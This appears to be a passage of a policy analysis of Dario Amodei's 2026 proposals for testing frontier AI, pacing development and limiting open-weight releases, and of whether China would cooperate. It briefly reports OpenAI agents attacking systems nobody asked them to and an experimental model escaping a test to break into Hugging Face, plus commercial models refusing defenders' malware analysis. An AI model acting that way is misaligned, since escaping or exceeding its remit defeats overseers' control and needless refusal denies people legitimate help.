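Amodei had described a testing system in his June essay. An independent evaluator would examine every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release. He compares the system to how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, and wants legal protections against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions.

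The June essay does not mention open weights, but the rule would affect them. Suppose a model can help design a pathogen and its developer has trained it to refuse. The model might pass testing if it is offered only through an API with filters and monitoring. It might fail if the developer wants to publish the weights, because the evaluator should assume that some users will remove the refusals. The government could then forbid publication and still allow the API. A less capable open-weight model would pass, so the rule would not ban open-weight models as a category. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei favours rules that "leave room for open-weights models while also addressing the specific risks".

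At the frontier, Amodei's testing requirement could still come close to a ban on open weights. If nobody finds safeguards that survive fine-tuning, every model with a sufficiently dangerous ability would fail the test as an open-weight release. In July Amodei pointed to research on modular training by Anthropic and AE Studio as one possible way to make such models safer. He also wants the government to be able to reverse a release, but this would work only for closed models, so testing would have to catch dangerous open-weight models before release. In June the trigger for testing was a compute threshold, which a distilled model can stay below, while the July statement refers to "sufficiently capable" models.

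### Slowing down by no more than the American lead

The day after the July statement, 1,324 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Amodei signed it, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into a plan in September. Amodei had become convinced that AI was speeding up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Under the plan, AI companies would give independent evaluators the same access as an employee. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would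 try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

Amodei writes, as quoted by Shultz, that the slowdown must be "limited by the lead" that US companies have over authoritarian regimes, since Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. He thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. A lead of several months is too short for that, but in May Anthropic had estimated that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. To gain time for safety work without China's agreement, Amodei therefore also wants Washington to withhold chips and, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, to stop Chinese companies using data centres abroad.

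The same reasoning gives the United States a motive to keep its strongest weights private, because publishing them would give the lead away. But a lead offers little protection against the misuse of open weights. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow down alone, notes that the case for coordination assumes China might otherwise take the lead. That is a fair challenge when the concern is a race between states, but open weights can be dangerous even if China never takes the lead. An open-weight Chinese model a year behind the frontier could help someone make a pathogen if frontier models could do so a year earlier.

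Amodei (2026) published the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, about a month before Democrats were due to take control of Congress, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Amodei proposes that US law require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. None of these five principles singles out open weights, though compulsory testing could cover them. On China, he still wants coordination on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

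### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with free Chinese ones. In *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that Amodei wanted restrictions to protect his company's advantage. The article also cites the American investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who read the September essay as a case for stopping open source and concentrating power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race at the time and preparing to go public. He doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

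Amodei's answer on the proposed ban is convincing because he opposed it, even though he concedes it would have shielded American companies from competition. His other proposals need to be judged separately. Action against distillation directly protects Anthropic's product. Chip controls hold back its Chinese rivals, but they also cost sales for Nvidia, which led the campaign for open weights and has its own commercial interest. Mandatory testing would apply to Anthropic too, but the tests would be harder to pass for developers of open-weight models, who cannot rely on filters or monitoring.

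The case for testing does not depend on trusting Amodei, since Bengio and GovAI reached similar conclusions and have no closed model to defend. Independent testing is the more important safeguard against self-interest. Amodei's plan would have outside evaluators run the tests and give government the power to block a release, which partly answers Karpf's objection.

Suspicion of Amodei's motives can still add to support for open models. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone, partly because he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it.

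### Containing China while asking for its cooperation

Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times that Amodei contradicts himself. Amodei accepts that a worldwide slowdown needs China's cooperation, but he also wants to slow China's progress and hopes his measures will widen America's lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years". Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called the September essay further proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony in AI".

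*Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter in The Straits Times, makes a milder version of the objection, about tone. It argues that it is unrealistic to describe China as a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. The letter cites a study in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, but concedes that the study did not cover political leaders.

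Anthropic replies in its May paper that talks on safety are most productive when the United States has a large lead, and that a close race pushes companies on both sides to release models without proper precautions. Amodei proposed in June that democracies form a coalition whose members share chips and deny them to adversaries, so that other countries have a reason to join. But members would have to reject AI-powered repression, so it is hard to see how China could join under its present government.

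A large lead might have the opposite effect. Bauschard (2026) warns in *The Race to What?* that an overwhelming American advantage could look to China like "a closing window", and cites a 2025 report on the danger that Beijing would move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became permanent. Neither side offers much direct evidence about how Chinese leaders would respond.

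Rivals can still cooperate where their interests overlap. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, while US chip controls remained in place. In a CBS interview that month, which Shultz describes, Amodei said the two countries could probably agree to ban the use of AI to make biological weapons. Such a ban would not require China to accept a weaker position, because neither country gains if terrorists obtain a pathogen. But if a joint slowdown began while America was ahead and was denying China the chips it needs to catch up, China would be agreeing to stay behind. Xiang's criticism is therefore strongest against the plan for a worldwide slowdown, and much weaker against common tests for biological risk.

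## Whether China would accept limits on open weights

Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, so a limit without China would leave out the most important developers. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that it was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

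The size of this delay, or capability gap, depends on what researchers measure. Raschka used general benchmark scores. In July, UK AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months in cyber skills. In October, the research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated six to seven months, also for cyber skills, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The cyber figures are a better guide to danger, but none of the three estimates covers biology.

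### How much time an American limit would buy

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 an American company finishes a model that can break into well-defended networks. If the company publishes the weights, everyone has that ability the same day. If all American developers withhold such weights, the public gets it when a Chinese developer publishes a comparable model. That would happen between May and August if the gap is four to seven months, or in April if it is three months, which is Raschka's figure.

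The limit would gain even less time if it applied only to the models that American companies now publish. Anyone can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so withholding a model as capable as Ergo would not keep any general ability from the public. An American limit gains time only if it stops a company from publishing a frontier model, and the leading American companies already keep the weights of such models private.

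Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was a real case of this kind. The cyber estimates would put an equally capable open-weight model somewhere between August and November. In July, a US–UK government analysis still rated the top Chinese models significantly behind in offensive cyber skills, according to Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*

The delay would be longer if Chinese developers had fewer chips, or if American companies used a new model privately for some months before selling access to it. Distillation, theft of the weights or a cheaper training method would shorten it. As progress speeds up, a six-month delay also means a larger gap in ability.

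How much defenders can do in that time depends on the threat. With early access to the withheld model, software companies could find flaws in widely used programs and send out automatic updates within a few months. Hospitals and power companies with old equipment would often need longer. A few months would help little against a new pathogen.

Defenders would also need a model that does not refuse their requests. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model. A delay is therefore most useful if developers give vetted defenders a version of the withheld model that does not refuse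 such requests.

### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, where Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Alex He argues in *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* that open models help Chinese companies attract developers, speed up the use of AI in industry and win users abroad, especially in countries without advanced AI of their own. Hall cites a Mozilla report that found seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight.

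Companies can also make money by publishing weights. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the strategy to Huawei's in telecoms: Chinese companies give the weights away, sell products and services around them, and benefit when customers come to depend on them. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng thinks his company loses little by publishing, because a competitor that downloads a model still has to learn to run it cheaply.

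US chip controls slow Chinese developers down but also give them another reason to publish their models' weights. Webster points out that a Chinese start-up with few chips struggles to serve its users while training its next model. If it publishes the weights, other companies can run the model on their own hardware.

A joint limit would hurt China more than the United States, because Moonshot and DeepSeek would give up one of their main ways of winning users, while OpenAI and Anthropic would lose little. China would probably want something in return, most obviously more chips, which Amodei wants Washington to withhold.

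China has also made access to AI part of its diplomacy. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whose 29 founding members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan. Hajdari (2026) notes in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* that the United States, Britain and the EU are not among them. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. According to Alex He, neither Xi's speech nor the announcement of the new body explicitly committed China to open-weight models. Still, China would find it awkward to promise these countries wider access and then agree with the United States to withhold the best models from them.

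Distrust makes a deal harder to reach. Alvin Wang Graylin found in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that export controls and US blacklisting of companies had overtaken tariffs as the main grievance. Ten days after the conference opened, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "politicizing and weaponizing" science and technology, in a statement translated by Sinocism (2026). Chinese officials could easily see an American proposal to limit open weights as another attempt to hold China back, especially since they value open models partly as a way to reduce the effect of the chip controls.

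### Signs that Beijing could tighten its rules

Webster notes that the second point in Xi's speech, after openness, was to "ensure security and controllability", and that Xi ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. A 2023 Chinese regulation on generative AI likewise requires the state to give development and security equal weight. Webster concludes that Beijing has embraced open models but has not decided how to balance them against security.

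Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will decide whether China limits open weights. People in China must verify their identity to use the main online platforms, the state watches those platforms closely, and developers build some political limits into the weights. Running the most capable models at full capacity can also require millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Webster thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests is more likely to prompt limits. Mark Witzke, a specialist in US–China technology policy, told Shen (2026) of the South China Morning Post that as open-weight models approach Mythos's level of cyber and biological risk, China may also find them too dangerous to release.

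China already has part of the system it would need to limit open weights. Hajdari reports that Chinese models must pass government safety and content reviews before release. But these reviews do not cover later changes to a model, such as the removal of its safeguards.

In June 2026 Chinese officials began private talks with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others about restricting foreign access to their best models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

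On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. Xie and Huang (2026), of the state news agency Xinhua, reported the commerce ministry's explanation, and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) gives further details.

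| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sharing technology that is already public through open releases or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| Publishing listed AI technology for the first time | Automatic licence, with almost immediate approval |
| Letting foreigners use a restricted model through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Installing a restricted model on servers abroad | Licence needed; automatic in lower-risk cases, such as the company's own cloud |
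| Exporting AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, or the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data | Banned |

The ministry's reasons resemble those of Western advocates of limits. It warned that malicious-code technology could endanger China and the rest of the world if "non-state actors" obtained it, and said AI must stay under human control. But the draft is more lenient on open publication than on many private transfers. *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Z.ai published the model's weights while the draft was still open for comment. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026), exporters had to register listed technology from the day the draft appeared, and within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases.

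Thorbecke (2026), in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, takes the draft as a sign that Beijing can stop the flow of open models but is not doing so now. That seems right. The draft is good evidence that China could enforce a limit, but only weak evidence that it wants one. Officials could later create a release threshold by making the automatic licence depend on a safety test. They could also apply the ban on malicious-code technology to a general-purpose model that is good at writing malware, though the ministry has not said they would.

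Companies may also stop publishing weights for commercial reasons. Alex He expects Chinese developers to protect their weights more closely if they catch up with American developers, because they would have more to lose by sharing. He notes that Beijing is already guarding the country's AI talent and technology, and that it forced the cancellation of Meta's planned $2 billion purchase of the AI company Manus. This could keep some dangerous models private without any agreement, but it would be unreliable, because a company that had fallen behind would still have a reason to publish, and it would take only one such company to make a dangerous model public.

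### What the United States and China have agreed so far

China signed the Bletchley Declaration at the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023, along with 27 other countries and the EU. The declaration calls for cooperation on the risks of frontier AI but is not binding and sets no limit on publishing weights. China's signature shows that it will discuss these risks in a forum that Western governments lead.

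US media reported that misuse of open models by non-state actors was one of three AI topics planned for the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing in May 2026. Neither government confirmed this, according to Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper in The Wire China. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the September talks produced a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, and that the two countries have also agreed to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons.

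The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. None of these commitments restricts the publication of weights. The incident channel could still help if criminals used an open-weight model in a large attack, since each government would need to know quickly that the other was not responsible.

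Loke and Casper think open-weight models are an unusually good subject for joint work between the US and China. Researchers in either country can download the same model and check whether it meets a standard, without having to trust the other side or build special facilities. Both governments also want open models to flourish, and a disaster involving an open model would probably turn the public in both countries against them. The two countries have already begun some of the work separately. China's internet regulator has urged developers of open models to look harder for security flaws, a Chinese think tank with government links has tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks, and a US government centre has tested DeepSeek's models.

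They propose starting with a technical working group that meets regularly to compare concerns and methods. It could later develop shared standards for high-risk open-weight models, and eventually red lines for closed models as well. This is more modest than the treaty Bengio wants, but it does not require either country to give anything up at the start. The proposal's main weakness is that outsiders can inspect an open-weight model only after its release.

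### Detecting a forbidden release

Breaches of a limit on open weights would be easy to detect. If many people can find and download a model, American or Chinese testers can too, and they could then fine-tune it, run the agreed tests and publish the results. A limit on training is much harder to check, because inspectors have to know where the chips are and how they are being used.

Some cases would still be difficult. A developer could upload the weights anonymously, and its government could say that they were stolen. Testers might also disagree about a model that becomes dangerous only after expert fine-tuning, so the two countries would have to agree on the tests in advance.

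But nobody can recall the copies once weights are released, so detecting a breach would not reverse it. Inspectors under most arms agreements can demand the destruction of a forbidden weapon, whereas under a limit on weights they could only stop the next release. The penalty would therefore have to be large enough to deter the first release, and to fall on the government as well as the company, since a struggling start-up may have little to lose.

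To reduce this risk, the two governments could each test their own developers' models with a common method, send each other the results and wait a month before allowing publication. Each could check the other's results once the weights were public. A government that had lied about a dangerous model would lose credibility, but the model would already be public.

Foreign testers would need access to the unpublished model to catch a false report in time. This would again require trust, but less of it, because the testers could use an API without receiving the weights. They could try dangerous requests and perhaps some fine-tuning, but could not test everything an attacker with the weights might do. Developers would also worry that the testers were distilling the model, so the two sides would need to limit the number and type of requests.

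A narrow limit is more realistic than a general one, and biology, where Amodei already sees a shared interest, is the best candidate. China's October draft would also ban the export of certain technologies for working with pathogens. Phoenix News (2026) quotes the commerce ministry as saying the ban is necessary to protect the health of all humanity. An agreement on cyber skills would be harder to reach, partly because the same model can find flaws for both defenders and attackers.

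### What states can do without China

Export controls cannot bring back published weights, but Khawam argues that they can still reduce the risks if governments apply them "at the right chokepoints". The most obvious chokepoint is before publication, when a government can apply a release threshold to its own developers whether or not China does the same.

Critics fear that such rules would let China take over the market. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow Chinese progress, and would lead universities, start-ups and governments around the world to build on Chinese models. This is a strong argument against a general ban but a weaker one against a threshold that affects only a few dangerous models. A proposal in Tech Policy Press similarly opposes a ban but would require developers of open models to reduce the risks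 to an acceptable level. In the United States, the rule would also have to survive in court. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

Governments can use chip controls to slow training in China, and they can also regulate the hardware that published models run on. If running the most capable models at full speed takes millions of dollars' worth of equipment, a small group of attackers would probably have to rent it. Governments could require cloud companies to check who rents large amounts of computing and to report suspicious use. This would work less well against attackers who use smaller models or can accept running a large one slowly.

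Blocking downloads looks less promising. The US government could order American hosting sites to remove a dangerous Chinese model. That would keep it from casual users and law-abiding businesses, but determined attackers would find another copy. Loke and Casper point out that China bans Hugging Face, yet Chinese companies made 41% of the models that people download from it.

The remaining option is to prepare for the day when a dangerous model becomes public. A US executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary testing of high-risk frontier models and directed agencies to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Early tests of a closed model can show defenders what an open-weight model may be able to do some months later. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious users elsewhere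 from getting comparable models. If he is right, the value of any US-only limit will depend largely on how many systems defenders repair before those models arrive.
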